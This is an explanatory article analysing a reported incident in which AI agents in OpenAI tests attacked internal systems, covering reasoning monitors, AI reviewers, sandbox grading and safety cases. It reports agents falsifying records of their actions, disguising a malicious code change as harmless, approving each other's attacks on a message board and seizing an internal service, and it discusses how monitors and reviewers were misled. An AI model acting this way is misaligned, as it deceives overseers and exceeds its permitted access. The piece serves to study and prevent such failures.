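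Monitoring of this kind works only as long as agents do not disguise their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues were struck that the agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a reviewer with the full transcript could have read that too. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning, apparently partly to avoid teaching them to disguise it. Nobody can be sure that future models will leave their reasoning undisguised.

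The records can also mislead a monitor. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified entries, all small and obvious trials. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read different logs from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators.

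AI reviewers also have weaknesses. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to private Hugging Face code under a harmless description. The AI tool that summarized the episode for Wijk and colleagues did not make clear that this was deceptive. When they asked a second AI tool to check, it suggested that the first may have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board, who were also attackers, had approved the change. The investigators thought that better instructions would have prevented some of these errors, and that a reasonable human with enough time would not have made most of them. But no human had time to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (word fragments).

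Isolation looks more promising, because it does not depend on interpreting what an agent is thinking. A test computer with no connection to anything else is very hard to leave. But useful agents need to install software, look things up and work with other programs, and each connection is a possible way out. Outsiders also have difficulty telling how good a company's isolation is. The head of Coder complains in TechRadar that until recently there was no precise way to compare sandboxes. He describes a scheme from March 2026 that grades each of seven layers of defense from 0, for no enforcement, to 4, for protection built into the system's structure. At grade 1, the program inside can ignore the rule. The existence of good sandboxes is only partly reassuring if most companies cannot say which grade their own deserve.

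Known methods would therefore probably have stopped this attack. Any one of several barriers could have done so, and OpenAI's staff had chances to intervene in May, June and early July. This supports LeCun's statement that the incident was preventable, but it does not establish whether any known method would correct the agents' behavior itself. OpenAI plans to penalize such conduct during training and to set thresholds for stopping a run, but it has not yet shown that these measures work. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, and to assess whether a developer's planned remedies would reliably address it.

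In September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies that run nuclear plants and railways already write them. Under this requirement, developers would have to pause when they were unsure whether continuing was safe. In early July, OpenAI's staff had repaired the flaw they knew about and had no proof that another existed, so they resumed the tests. To make a safety case, they would have had to explain why agents that had just taken control of one internal service would not do the same to another, and it is hard to see how they could have done so convincingly.

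Such a rule would also reduce competitive pressure if it applied to every company. Its value would depend on who judges the safety case, since a company that writes and approves its own can repeat its mistakes. For the most capable models, some of the evidence would have to come from tests that a model might recognize as tests.

One of the three investigators wrote a personal account on the blog Planned Obsolescence, with a subtitle calling the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". That it might be the last is a guess, but there is a reasonable case for it, because the failures of more capable agents may be much harder to study. People learned so much from this attack because the agents were clumsy, left their messages where investigators could find them and explained themselves at great length.
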